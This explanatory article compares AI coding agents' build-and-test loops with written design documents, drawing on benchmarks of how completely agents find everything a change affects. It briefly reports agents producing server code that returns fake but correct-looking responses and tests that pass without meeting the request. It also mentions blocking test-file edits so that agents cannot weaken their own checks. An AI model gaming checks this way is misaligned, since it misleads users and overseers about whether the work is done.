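# AI coding agents and up-front software design: what iterating against running code finds and what it misses

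## What does a design document do, and what would agents do instead?

Engineers write a design document before the code to state what they will build, how they will build it, and what else in the system the new work affects. They do this because a feature that looks small to a customer can require changes in many parts of a large program, and the engineer who adds it seldom knows all of them. Coding agents make another approach possible. A coding agent is an AI model that reads a codebase (a program's full source text), edits files, runs commands and uses the results to decide its next step. An engineer can ask one to build the feature immediately, run the result, have other agents search it for faults, and discard the attempt if it isn't good enough. The two approaches differ mostly in when and how engineers discover what a change affects.

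### How a feature reaches a large codebase

Most organisations move software through six stages: planning, design, building, testing, deployment and maintenance. Traditionally, a different role owns each stage, according to *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Product managers write requirements, technical architects turn them into designs, engineers build the designs, quality-assurance teams test the result and release teams ship it.

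Engineers add new code to existing code through a pull request. They start a branch (a separate line of development), make their edits there and ask colleagues to accept them. *CR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, defines a pull request as a set of commits (saved steps of work), the cumulative diff (all the lines added and removed) and metadata such as a title and an author. Reviewers comment on the diff, and once they approve it, someone merges the branch. According to GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI*, the code-hosting site introduced the pull request in 2008 with a merge button that stayed disabled until another developer had approved. Almost all coding agents still submit their work through pull requests.

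A diff contains only the lines that somebody changed, so a reviewer who reads nothing else will probably miss code that should have changed but didn't.

### The jobs of a design document

Industrial Empathy's *Design Docs at Google*, an engineer's account, describes, for example, a fairly informal document of about ten to twenty pages for a larger project, or one to three for a small improvement. Such a document does several jobs, and an agent might take over one without the rest.

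Google's engineers put the most emphasis on using a design document to choose among approaches. They set out the project's goals and its non-goals, which are things it could reasonably have aimed for but deliberately does not. They then defend one design against the alternatives by comparing trade-offs. Industrial Empathy makes this the test of whether to write the document. If the solution is obvious and the text amounts to an implementation manual, the engineer should probably have written the program right away.

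Engineers also use the document to work out what the change affects. Researchers call this change impact analysis, and the things affected the impact set. *A Dataset and Preliminary Study of Using GPT-5 for Code-change Impact Analysis* (2025) asks the model for every entity in a program's Java code that engineers must modify as a direct result of a first, "seed" change. *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis* (2026) also counts code that they must create. Both definitions cover only code, but the impact set for a real feature has to include everything that engineers must change or recheck for the change to be complete. That includes code paths (the routes that execution can take through a program, such as a web form or a nightly job) and database objects (anything defined in a database, such as a table, column, index, view or trigger). A member of the impact set that engineers leave unchanged,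 or change inconsistently, is an integration gap.

A design document in Google's style does only part of this job. Authors often draw a diagram of the surrounding systems and discuss roughly how they will store data. They also have to consider concerns common to every project, such as security, privacy and observability (how well engineers can tell from outside what a running system is doing). But Industrial Empathy advises against pasting in complete interface or database definitions, which are verbose and soon out of date. A document that follows this advice will name the systems involved but is unlikely to list every column and export, because the practice doesn't call for a full inventory of affected places.

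Settling interfaces and invariants is a narrower job. An interface is the agreed way one part of a system calls another, including inputs, outputs and errors. Once two teams have agreed on it, each can build its own side. An invariant is a condition that must always hold, such as an order's total equaling the sum of its items. Industrial Empathy has no heading for invariants, but in one example that comes close, readers of a design for a new database would want to know whether "ACID compliance" is a goal. ACID compliance covers a group of guarantees, including that a transaction happens completely or not at all.

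A design document also helps people reach agreement. A draft goes to close colleagues, then to a wider group, and sometimes to a formal meeting with very senior engineers, who can read a design but could not read every code change. According to Industrial Empathy, these reviews are valuable mainly because reviewers raise problems while it is still easy to change course.

A design document is still provisional. Implementation exposes wrong guesses, and authors should update the text when it does, though they often do not. Engineers who write design documents can also try things out, and Industrial Empathy lists "I tried it out and it works" among the best arguments for a design.

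### What agents do instead

The programmer Simon Willison writes in *What is agentic engineering?* that agents "run tools in a loop to achieve a goal". For a coding agent, the most important tool is the one that executes code. When asked for a feature, the agent searches the repository, which holds the code and its history, and reads the files that look relevant. It edits them, runs the program or its tests, reads the errors, and edits again. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, which describes the company's own coding agent, gives the example of a request to fix failing tests. The agent might run the test suite, read the error output, find and read the source files behind the errors, edit them, and run the tests again. It chooses each step based on what the previous one returned.

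The same loop can produce much larger pieces of work. *Building an AI-Native Engineering Team*, a guide from OpenAI, which makes the rival agent Codex, describes agents that build a whole feature in one run, including data models, interfaces, screens, tests and documentation, and fix build errors as they appear.

An agent needs a clear condition for when to stop. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* recommends a target that the agent can check without asking anyone, such as every test in a named file passing. It also recommends automatically blocking edits to test files during a fix, so that the agent cannot weaken the check on its own code. A test oracle is whatever determines whether a program's output is right, such as a test suite or an older version of the program whose output the new one should match. The loop corrects the faults that the oracle detects. If no test covers an export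 file, the agent sees no error when the export breaks.

Several agents can work at once. Anthropic's documentation describes giving each session its own git worktree, with a separate directory and branch but a shared history, so that one agent can build a feature while another fixes a bug. OpenAI's *Worktrees* describes the same arrangement for Codex. A team could also have several agents build the same feature and keep the best attempt.

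Teams differ in how far this replaces the design document, even inside one company. In Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026), Fiona Fung, who directs engineering for Claude Code, reports that her team moved its planning from design documents towards prototypes and pull request discussions. The team gives prototypes to internal users and acts on their feedback. Its earlier six-month roadmap was out of date by the third month.

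Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, a lesson for engineers outside the company, starts with a written plan. In plan mode the agent can read the code but cannot edit it. It drafts a plan that lists the files to change, the order of work, the risks, and the tests that will check the result. The engineer asks what the change could break and which options the agent rejected, then approves the plan before the agent writes any code. The lesson's sample plan names three files and one risk. Such a plan is a short design document drafted by an agent. Specification-driven development goes further. Engineers first write and review a specification, a statement of required behaviour precise enough to check code against, and an agent then implements it. Agents can also read design documents. One of the first security tools Anthropic automated took in a project's design document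 and looked for likely vulnerabilities.

Agents can help search for the places a change would affect before anyone writes code, so a choice between writing first and building first is a simplification. OpenAI's guide says that agents can immediately trace code paths that used to take engineers hours or days to trace. The guide gives no figure for how many paths the agents miss, and it leaves the team to judge whether the findings are complete.

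### Audits that read and audits that run

After the loop, an agent audits the finished code for faults. Audits differ in how much of the program the agent can see and in whether it runs anything.

The narrowest kind of automated review gives the model only the diff. OpenAI says most earlier attempts worked this way, and its researchers now consider repository-wide tools and code execution necessary. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about OpenAI's internal reviewer, Trębacz (2025) reports that review works significantly better when the model can see the whole repository than when it sees only the diff.

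An agent can also explore a repository without running the code. In the experiments in *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), the agent had up to 100 steps to move through the files and trace dependencies, but could not execute the project's code or tests. Anthropic sells a similar review service. According to Anthropic's *Code Review*, several agents examine the diff and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem, and a further step filters out false alarms. The findings never block a merge. The service has read-only access and neither builds nor runs the program, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

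Other audits do run the program. OpenAI describes a Codex reviewer that compares the stated intent of a pull request with the submitted changes, and runs code and tests to check behaviour. Anthropic offers a deeper review in a cloud sandbox, an isolated computer on which agents independently reproduce every finding before they report it. Reproducing findings protects well against false alarms but does less to catch omissions, because an agent can only reproduce a fault that some agent has already suspected, and the review normally examines the diff between the new branch and the main code.

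### One cancelled item, ten places

Suppose an online shop lets customers cancel a whole order and now wants to let them cancel a single item. The change affects ten places, although the feature sounds like one new button.

| Place | What it is | What the change requires |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | The customer's view of an order | A cancel button beside each item |
| Public interface | The route by which partners' programs manage orders | A request that cancels one item, with suitable errors |
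| Admin tool | The screen that support staff use | The same operation under the same rules |
| Nightly invoice job | A program that bills customers overnight | An invoice without the cancelled item |
| Order total | A stored number | Subtraction of the item's price |
| Stock count | A stored number | Return of the unit to stock |
| Refund record | A row for money owed to the customer | A refund for part of an order |
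| Cached summary | A saved copy of the order for fast display | A refresh after each cancellation |
| Sales report view | A stored database query that managers consult | Revenue without cancelled items |
| CSV export | A plain-text table for the accountants | Correct treatment of cancelled items |

Some of these are easy to find. An engineer or agent who searches for the code that cancels an order will probably find the web page, the public interface and the admin tool. But the search could miss the CSV export, which reads the same table on its own schedule and may never call the cancellation code or be mentioned in it. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) observes that a reviewer who analyses impact by hand must hold a mental model of the entire execution flow, which most cannot do. It gives the example of a small diff that affects many modules by changing a default timeout or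 the format in which a program writes out data.

Recall is the share of real items that a search finds, and precision is the share of reported items that are real. If an agent reports twelve places, and eight of them are among the shop's ten, its recall is 8/10, or 80%, and its precision is 8/12, or about 67%. Somebody then spends an hour checking the four false reports. If nobody else finds the two missing places, they are integration gaps, and they can leave wrong data in the shop's records without any error message. The same measures apply to audits, which search for faults instead of places. OpenAI's researchers describe a trade-off in audits, where a reviewer told to share as many findings as possible catches more real bugs but also reports more false ones.

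An agent with high recall can still often leave a change incomplete. Suppose it finds each of the ten places with 95% probability, independently of the others. Its average recall is 95%, but the chance that it finds all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. At 99% per place, that chance rises to about 90%, and raising it to 95% would require roughly 99.5% per place. With thirty places, an agent that finds each one with 95% probability would find them all only about 21% of the time.

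Independence is a strong assumption, because real misses probably cluster. An agent that never opens the reporting code will miss both the sales report view and the CSV export. If the agent has a 0.95 probability of finding each place, its chance of finding all ten can be anywhere from 50% to 95%, depending on how much the misses overlap. Some places are also harder to find than others. If nine have a probability of 0.99 and the CSV export has 0.60, average recall is still about 95%, but the chance of a complete change is 55% even if misses are independent, and nearly all of the risk comes from one file.

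In theory, a second search helps a great deal. Two independent searches, each with a 0.95 chance of finding any given place, would together find all ten about 98% of the time. That figure holds only if the second searcher isn't prone to missing the same places as the first. This is partly why Anthropic suggests giving the final check to an agent with a fresh context, free of the assumptions behind the code.

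A design can be unsound even if somebody has found its whole impact set. The shop could delete the cancelled item from the order, mark it as cancelled and keep it, or add a second line with a negative price, and it could apply any of these choices consistently in all ten places. Deleting the item keeps the total simple but removes the shop's own evidence of what the customer first ordered. Marking it preserves the history, but every present and future query has to check for the mark. Willison regards choosing among such solutions as the engineer's real craft. Researchers can test how well an agent finds the impact set by comparing its list with the changes that engineers eventually had to make. That comparison can't settle whether the shop should mark items or delete them, because the answer depends on what the shop will want from its order history in a few years.

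## How often do agents find everything a change must touch?

When a change affects many parts of a large codebase, current agents usually find most of the affected places but often miss some. Vendors describe this ability more favorably. OpenAI's guide says agents can instantly trace which services a feature involves and can modify dozens of files "while maintaining consistency". Agents are fast, but several groups have now measured how completely they make such changes, and the results are less favorable than the vendors' descriptions.

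### How an agent searches, and what it can't see

Agents mostly begin with text search. They take a word from the request, such as a function name, and run a program like grep, which lists every line in the repository that contains it. This needs no preparation and works on any text, including comments and settings, but it also returns unrelated lines that contain the same word. Agents can also follow references with a language server, a program that parses the code and works out which function each call refers to. This excludes the unrelated matches, but it works only on text that the server can parse as code.

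Xu (2026), in *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?*, compared text search with a language server in a small preliminary study. When Claude Opus 4.8 had to list every call to five functions in a Python library, it found about two-thirds of the calls with either tool. Precision, the share of listed calls that were real, was 76% with text search and 100% with the language server. Xu attributes the missed calls to the agent's lack of thoroughness.

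Text search did better than the language server when the agent had to edit. On six renames that each spread over two to six files, the agent with text search changed every place every time. With the language server it completed 67% of the renames, or 83% if the server also returned the surrounding lines. One place it missed was a comment containing the old name, which a language server doesn't count as a reference. But a rename is the easiest case for text search because every affected place contains the old name, whereas the online shop's CSV export may not contain the word "cancel" at all.

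Some calls don't contain the full name of the function they call. Suppose the shop's code joins "cancel_" to a word from the customer's request and calls whatever function has the resulting name. A search for "cancel_item" will find the function but not the line that calls it, and a language server will probably miss that line too. SQL, the language of database queries, causes a similar problem because programs often store queries as plain strings, which a language server for Python or Java treats as text. A text search finds a column if the query spells out its name, but not if the query selects all columns.

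Triggers and views are even harder to find. A trigger is code that the database runs when a row changes, so no application code calls it. An agent can find one only if its definition is in the repository or if the agent queries the live database. *Living Databases* (2026) points out that existing systems don't version views alongside the tables they read, so altering a table can invalidate a view that nobody has edited.

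An agent also can't search a repository it hasn't been given or look up a convention nobody has written down. *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (2026) tested unwritten rules by asking models to write SQL from a database schema (the description of its tables and columns). When the prompt left out the constraints the data had to obey, the SQL checked none of them in any of 60 trials. One of those constraints was that an identifier be unique, which the schema didn't declare but most engineers would assume. When the prompt spelled out every constraint, 4 of 60 responses still contained no check.

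Tests and trial runs fill some of these gaps. Tests record behaviour that somebody cared about, so an agent that reads the invoice job's tests may learn that cancellations affect invoices. Running the program reveals calls built at run time, but only on the paths that the chosen inputs take. *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) looked for structural faults in model-written code, such as a call, a setting or a schema that doesn't fit the rest of the repository. The vast majority of these faults got past type checks, tests and security scanners. Tests are also part of the impact set, since a change in behaviour can make them wrong. On the 509 tasks in *TestEvo-Bench* (2026) that required updating tests after a code change, the best success rate was 74.6%, and it was lower on the most recent tasks.

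### Naming every file

Fattha, Chua and colleagues (2026) measured this most directly in *Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization*. For 105 issues from three open-source Python projects, they gave agents the code as it stood before the fix and asked which files had to change. They compared the answers with the files engineers had actually changed. Codex, running GPT-6.1-Terra, reached an F1 score of 0.751 on source files. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are.) On average it named the complete set for 50 of the 105 issues. For the 83 issues with at least two source files in the set, it did so for 29, or 35%.

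The much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, exploring the repository in a plain agent loop with search and file-reading tools, had a lower F1 of 0.695 but named the complete set for 51 issues. Fattha and colleagues give separate precision and recall for 19 of the issues, from the automation tool Ansible. Both agents had 64% recall on these issues, and Codex did better only in precision. Xu found the same pattern with search tools. The two agents also differed in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model, but it gives little reason to expect that a stronger model alone will produce complete lists.

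Reading the repository matters far more. Haiku scored only 0.199 when it had to answer from the issue text alone, and 36% of the paths it named pointed to source files that didn't exist.

Agents missed some kinds of files more often than others. On Ansible, Codex found 73% of the code files but 23% of the documentation files, which were mostly prose guides that the issues never mentioned. On the web browser qutebrowser, it found 91% of the documentation files, because nine of the eleven documentation changes were to a single reference page generated from a settings file. An agent that opened the settings file could trace the connection to that page. Hardly any agent predicted the exact paths of new tests and changelog entries, but this is a harsh measure because the engineers could have chosen other names.

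These figures probably understate what an agent would find in ordinary use. Fattha and colleagues counted every file in the merged change as necessary, although engineers sometimes include unrelated cleanup. Their agents also only had to name files, whereas an agent that edits and runs the code will discover some of the places it missed when something breaks.

Scores are lower at a finer level of detail. *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis* hand-labelled 1,931 changed methods, fields and classes, separating the change that fixed the bug from the further changes it made necessary. Given the first group, its best system predicted the second with an F1 of 33%. That system ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model, so the score is a poor guide to current agents.

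*SWE Refactor Bench* (2026) shows that agents can leave a change slightly incomplete even when they build and run the result. Each of its 20 tasks requires moving a whole repository to different technology, such as another programming language. Of the 340 runs in which the agent carried out the migration instead of copying the old code, 58% passed at least 99% of the fixed checks, but only 26% passed all of them.

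### Changes across several repositories

Many features need edits in more than one repository. *WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 120 real changes of this kind, half bug fixes and half features. The researchers searched linked pull requests in 103 software ecosystems (groups of repositories that support a common product or platform) and kept changes that needed substantive edits in two or three repositories. The agent receives one request, worded as much like the original issues as possible, along with all the target repositories and up to 20 others. It solves a task only if hidden tests show that the new behaviour works and existing behaviour survives in every target repository. Some inherited tests required details that the request didn't specify, such as the exact wording of an error message, so the researchers revised the tests for 88 tasks.

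The researchers tested seven combinations of a model and an agent program. The best, GPT-5.6-sol in Codex, solved 42.5% of the tasks, although it fixed at least one repository in 83%. Two of the researchers then read the edits and logs from every failed run and sorted the failures into three groups. The table converts their percentages into numbers of tasks.

| Model and agent program | Solved (of 120) | Failed to recognise a needed change | Recognised it but didn't make it | Edited every target repository but still failed |
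|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, Codex | 51 | 26 | 2 | 41 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, Claude Code | 45 | 16 | 4 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 42 | 20 | 5 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Code | 39 | 25 | 1 | 55 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Code | 32 | 27 | 7 | 54 |
| GLM 5.3, Claude Code | 24 | 29 | 9 | 58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Code | 13 | 40 | 56 | 11 |

Gemini failed differently from the other six combinations. In just over half of its failures, it recognised a needed change but didn't deliver it, and in most of those runs it was still investigating or planning when it stopped. The other six failed mainly after editing every repository that needed a change. They failed to recognise a needed change in 13% to 24% of all tasks.

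That range understates how often agents overlook something, because of the order in which Wang and colleagues sorted the failures. If every target repository had received a substantive edit, they classified the failure as occurring after editing, even if the agent had missed a place inside one of them. Two tasks from Sentry, an error-monitoring service that publishes a separate library for each programming language, show the difference.

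In one case, the request was for the same tracing policy in the Go, Python and Ruby libraries. Codex said, "The target is the Go SDK," and later read the Python code as a reference for its Go work. The Go library passed all 14 of its new tests, while Python passed 0 of 22 and Ruby 0 of 13. This counts as a failure to recognise the scope of the change.

The other task concerned "baggage", a header that services use to pass details of a request to one another. Sentry's code was overwriting existing baggage. Codex corrected the Python modules for HTTPX, a library that sends web requests, and a shared helper in Ruby. It ran the HTTPX tests and a Ruby check, and everything passed. But the Python library's integration for Celery, which sends background jobs through a queue, still overwrote the baggage. The run counts as a failure after editing because Codex had edited both repositories, although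 the fault was an ordinary missed integration. Opus 5 made a similar omission in a Rust task, where it treated a start-up script as a separate route and didn't change it.

Other failures in this group were not omissions. In a third Sentry task, the request called for structured data, but the agent changed both the sender and the receiver of a message to use a plain string. Its own tests also used strings, and they passed.

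Wang and colleagues also tried giving the agent one repository at a time, with the same prompts, on 89 of the tasks. Separate runs fixed 12 of the 20 repositories that the agent had left untouched and failing in the joint runs, but only 5 of the 53 that it had edited unsuccessfully. The two groups differ in difficulty, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a short document naming the affected repositories would prevent many of the omissions and few of the faulty edits. In separate runs, however, the agent can't see the related code. Separate runs solved 32 of the 89 tasks in full, compared with 36 for joint runs, and used about three times as many requests to the model.

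### When the whole answer is in front of the agent

An agent that replaces an old program has an unusually good source of requirements, since the old code contains every rule that the new code must reproduce. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (Alves, Politowski and Montandon, 2026) tested this kind of replacement on business software for shopping malls, written in Visual Basic 6 and in use for over two decades. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 moved 12 features to C#, keeping the same database. It received the old source files and one standard prompt per feature, but no human feedback.

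Before the runs, the engineer who maintains the system listed 331 "instructions" in the old code. These were 160 business rules, such as a check for duplicate codes, and 171 database operations. He later compared the two versions rule by rule and ran both to compare the data they stored. A second engineer judged the rules independently and agreed with him on 149 of the 160.

The agent reproduced 231 of the 331 instructions, which is the headline "equivalence" of 70%. The results table shows 80% because it averages the percentages for the twelve features, giving small features the same weight as large ones. Both figures are correct, and they differ because two complex features hold 130 of the instructions and 69 of the 100 failures. Without those two, the agent reproduced 170 of 201, or 85%. The 92% that Alves and colleagues report for simple features is the midpoint between 100% for database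 operations and 83% for rules. Counting instructions instead gives 68 of 75, or 91%. For two features, the failure counts in their text contradict their tables. The tables are more reliable because they add up to the stated total of 100.

The reasons for the failures are more informative than the percentage:

| What went wrong | Instructions |
|---|---|
| The agent left out an adjacent module, such as a data import or a report | 42 |
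| It left out a database operation | 22 |
| It left out a rule | 20 |
| It left out a link to another module | 10 |
| It wrote the code but got it wrong | 6 |

Of the 100 failures, 94 were omissions, even though the missing instructions were in files the agent had been told to use. One of the complex features handles purchase requests. In the old version, saving a request could also email its approvers, and the request stayed pending until they approved it. The new version saved the request and its items as open and sent no email, so the approval step was missing. Someone who tried the new screen would still have seen a request save correctly.

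Size doesn't fully explain which rules the agent missed. It reproduced 92% of the rules in a 4,158-line feature for negotiating proposals, but 67% in a 926-line feature for managing brands. The larger feature keeps its rules together in well-defined classes. In the smaller one, a filter that discards invalid brands sits in the code behind a form, and the agent overlooked it. It also missed a rule against deleting certain codes, because the list of protected codes came from a setting that the program loads from the database at start-up.

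Having the right file in its context therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will act on everything in it. The test was severe, though, because sessions averaged under five minutes and nobody asked the agent to check for what it had left out. Alves and colleagues expect repeated passes to raise the scores. The test also used Opus 4.6, which is no longer a leading model.

### Changing the database and the application together

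Agents do well on database tasks that point them to the object needing work. The database provider Supabase (2026) published a benchmark with tasks such as building a schema or repairing an access rule. Without extra guidance, Codex with GPT-5.6-sol scored 100% and Claude Code with Opus 5 scored 95%.

A real feature requires changes in several places. *Analyzing the Adoption of Database Management Systems* (2026) cites an earlier study of a large open-source system in which application code and database files had a strong tendency to change together. The same rule can also be written in more than one place. According to *Bug Finding With Agentic Symbolic Execution* (2026), web applications often declare a constraint inconsistently in the database, the model (the application code that represents a table) and the user interface, and the bugs it reports cluster at the boundaries between these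 layers. An engineer who makes a field optional has to find the constraint in all three.

Agents sometimes skip the database. *FullStack-Agent* (2026) examined errors in web applications that agents had built from scratch. In 34.3% of the server-side errors, the code returned a fake response that looked correct, without reading or saving any data. An agent that checked only the screen would probably have missed these errors.

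The schema may also be in another repository. One WideSWE task required an Ansible reporting tool to query data that a separate service had stored. When the agent could see both repositories, it read the service's definitions and used the right tables and the field "started_at". When it could see only the reporting tool's repository, it guessed and wrote a query for a different table and a field called "started".

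Lincoln Loop's *Claude Pitfalls* describes a database change that could have disrupted an application's users. The engineer Stuart MacKay asked Claude to add text search to an application built with Django, a Python web framework. Claude wrote a migration, a script that alters the database, to add a search column to five tables and an index (a lookup structure that speeds up queries) on each new column. The script ran successfully on a copy of the production database. Codex then reviewed the pull request and warned that PostgreSQL, the database system, would block all writes to each table while it built the index. One table had 3.1 million rows, so users might have been unable to save anything for minutes. MacKay could not have noticed this during the trial run because he was the only user.

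Claude agreed and rewrote the script to build the indexes without blocking writes. MacKay was still puzzled that the original had finished so quickly, and asked whether it mattered that the new column was empty in every row. Claude replied that this kind of index skips empty values and would build in milliseconds. If so, the danger had been slight. Both agents had examined the index without connecting it to the instruction a few lines away that created the empty column. The review had still found a dependency that the trial run couldn't reveal, but this oversight made its estimate of the severity wrong.

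negiadventures' *Agent-Safe Database Migrations with Expand-Contract and Rollback Checkpoints* (2026) argues that agents are surprisingly decent at adding a column and updating the matching code, but much worse at renaming one safely. Other programs that use the table, such as background workers, old jobs and reporting queries, may keep using the old name. This is one engineer's judgement without data, but it fits the omissions in the migration study and the Celery case.

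The table below summarizes the pattern. Its database entries are based mostly on single cases and practitioners' experience, while the other rows are based on measurements. Human engineers also overlook affected code, but none of these experiments tested them on the same tasks.

| Part of the change | Usually found | Usually missed |
|---|---|---|
| Application code | Existing files that contain the name of the thing being changed | Other routes to the same result, such as a background job or start-up script |
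| Business rules | Explicit checks in the feature's main classes | Filters in form code, and rules that depend on stored settings |
| Connected modules | The main steps of the feature | Emails, imports, reports and approval steps |
| Other repositories | The repository where the agent starts work | A sibling library that needs the same change |
| Database | The new column, its index and the matching application code | Reporting queries, old jobs, and the effect on people using the table during the change |
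| Documentation | Reference pages generated from code or settings | Prose guides that the request doesn't mention |

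## Can running the code replace thinking the design through first?

Running code exposes many wrong guesses that a reader of a design document would miss. For example, an agent that overlooks part of a change when it searches the code may still find it by building the feature and seeing what breaks. Some engineers even argue that a trial build is a better way to design software than a document, because the real problems appear only when someone writes code. But running code reveals only faults that some check can detect, and a design mistake can pass every check until a later feature, another team or years of stored data depend on it.

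### The case for building first

The argument predates today's agents. In 2024, some experienced engineers were recommending that a team start a large change with a pull request it never intends to merge. An engineer writes a rough version of the feature, shows it to colleagues early and asks whether the approach is right. If the approach is wrong, the engineer throws the code away and tries another. Once the approach is right, the engineer rebuilds the feature as a series of small, clean pull requests, adds the missing tests along the way, and keeps the rough version as a record of the idea.

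Supporters of this method also point out that most teams let their design documents become outdated. A pull request is dated, so readers don't expect it to describe the current code.

An up-front design also can't include what nobody knows yet. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces 61 programming tasks that start with a rough request and add requirements as work proceeds. Of the 147 groups of later requirements, 85 depended on new information from the user or on a discovery that nobody could have made earlier. The researchers planned these sequences themselves from public feature requests, so the share in real projects could be quite different.

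Agents strengthen the case by making discarded attempts cheap. Engineers used to think for a long time before starting partly because a bad first idea was expensive to abandon. For a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend small programs, Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* lists an average cost of $0.99 per extension with Claude Opus 5.5 and $3.87 with GPT-6 Astra at a high effort setting. At these prices, a team could try several ideas in an afternoon and compare working programs.

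Even supporters of coding first keep the design document for some situations. It helps when many teams need to comment, when an idea is too far off to code, or when junior engineers would hesitate to criticise a senior colleague's working program. It is also safer in a company that tends to ship its prototypes. The risk of shipping a prototype is probably greater with agents, because their first attempts often look finished.

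### One project, built twice

In *Eight years of wanting, three months of building with AI*, Lalit Maganti (2026) describes a project that he had put off for eight years and then began with almost no up-front design. He wanted a formatter, a checker and editor support for the query language of SQLite, a widely used database. These tools needed a parser, the component that works out a query's structure, and it had to read queries exactly as SQLite does. SQLite has more than 400 grammar rules and no formal specification of how to parse them.

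In January 2026 he delegated almost all the design and coding to Claude Code. By the end of the month he had a working parser, a formatter, a web demonstration and more than 500 tests. When he reviewed the code in detail, he found functions scattered through unrelated files and some files that ran to several thousand lines. He also didn't understand large parts of the code that extracted the grammar from SQLite. He threw everything away and started again, mostly in a different programming language. This time he made the design decisions himself and reviewed every change. He released the tools in mid-March, after about 250 hours of work in total.

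The first version did show that the approach could work, and it left Maganti with tests he could reuse. He also credits the agent with getting him started at all, because he finds it easier to criticise a concrete prototype than to plan in the abstract.

It didn't give him a design, though. He spent weeks on structures that "felt productive in the moment but collapsed under scrutiny". Because the agent could rewrite code so quickly, he kept postponing the hard decisions, and the confusing code made it harder to think about them. The tests also gave him false comfort. Several times he thought of a new test case and realised that a whole component had the wrong design.

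Maganti's explanation is that an agent can check an implementation locally by seeing whether the code compiles, the tests pass and the output matches the request, but design has no equivalent check. He noticed this most with the public interface, the set of functions that other programmers would call. He spent several days correcting, by hand, choices he thought any experienced engineer would have avoided. No test measures whether an interface is pleasant to use or will help people solve their problems.

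Maganti's account is one person's experience, and he only wonders whether he would have been faster thinking the architecture through alone. It also doesn't refute the throwaway method, which calls for early review and a quick decision to discard. He let the first version grow for most of a month before he examined it closely.

### Why iteration converges on the test

A run reveals a fault only if it reaches the faulty code with data that triggers an error, the error changes something observable, and the test checks that result against a correct expectation. If any of these conditions isn't met, the fault remains and the agent sees a pass.

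Suppose an agent adds single-item cancellation to the online shop, and the tests cancel an item and check the order total and the refund. The nightly invoice job doesn't run during the tests, so they don't trigger the fault in it. The sales report does run, but its test checks only that it has a row for each day, so the wrong revenue figure passes. The agent corrects the total and the refund until every test passes, then stops.

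More iteration won't help at this point. The chance of ending with a correct program is the chance that the agent reaches a passing version multiplied by the chance that a passing version is correct. Longer loops can push the chance of passing towards 100%, but if only 60% of passing versions do what the shop wanted, the overall chance can't rise above 60% until somebody improves the oracle.

Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, show how wide the gap can be between passing tests and working correctly. They had Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, write new versions of ten Linux utilities from their user manuals. Before writing any code, agents turned each manual into a checklist and a set of tests, then wrote an architecture and a plan, which another agent criticised. They then wrote the code, repeating the work until the tests passed,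 and other agents audited the result.

One of the utilities was make, which builds other software from a file of instructions. The new version passed all the agent-written tests and more than 20 rounds of audit, yet at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers found the missing features by using it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other packages, including PostgreSQL and SQLite. Fixing make took about another week. The agents had written the program and its tests from the same manual, so anything they overlooked while reading was likely to be missing from both.

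The new version of `less`, which displays text one screen at a time, passed 1,217 of its 1,221 tests even though eleven of its command-line options did nothing. Some tests ran the right code but checked only that the program accepted an option, not that the option changed what the program did.

Shafique and colleagues also ran fuzz tests, which feed a program large amounts of random input and record whether it crashes or hangs. They found 5 distinct failures in the agent-written programs and 19 in the established human-written ones. That is a good result for the agents, but fuzz tests can't detect missing features. The agents' version of the command shell dash avoided one crash by rejecting an unusual construction that the original tries to process. Their file-transfer program avoided another crash by leaving out support for other character sets, so it silently discards accented letters typed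 at its prompt.

The written designs didn't prevent these problems. The plan for `less` correctly listed a scrolling mechanism that several options needed, but the agents never built it. Many ambiguities in the manuals became apparent only during coding, as supporters of building first would expect.

### Errors that survive into the next extension

Many mistakes matter most when someone extends the feature. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 73 features from the histories of 53 repositories, following each feature through 2 to 10 stages of growth. Ten agents worked alone. At each stage, an agent received written requirements and an exact description of the interface, and it built on its own earlier code. It could write and run any tests. Hidden tests scored each stage, but the agent never saw the scores, and nobody corrected a failed stage. At the end, another set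 of tests checked the whole feature on the final code.

Across all agents, 62.7% of runs passed the initial stage and 28.5% ended with the whole feature working. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, at 83.6% and 49.3%. Agents completed only 1.5% of features with five or more stages. A quarter of the runs that passed their last stage failed the test of the whole feature, so checking only the latest extension would have missed some of the failures.

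Some of this fall comes from multiplying the pass rates of successive stages. Agents that had passed every stage so far passed the next one 70.1% of the time. The expected success rate on a two-stage feature is therefore about 0.627 × 0.701, or 44%, and agents actually completed 44.4%. When all earlier stages had passed, the pass rate didn't decline at later stages, so there is little sign that correct code became harder to extend as the feature grew. But agents almost never recovered from a mistake. Of 525 runs with at least one failed stage, only 14 ended with a working feature.

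Agents failed to recover mainly because they built on faulty code without noticing. After passing a stage, they passed the next stage's tests of new behaviour 70.2% of the time, but after failing one, only 22.6% of the time. Harder features explain some of this gap, and weaker agents might too. When the researchers compared agents on the same stage of the same feature, the rates were still 72.6% and 29.0%. In logs of the runs, which give more direct evidence, earlier defects contributed to 72.9% of the failures at later stages. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Agents did notice it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those. Three AI models labelled these logs, and a human reviewer agreed with them on 56 of 60 sampled judgements about whether the agent had noticed.

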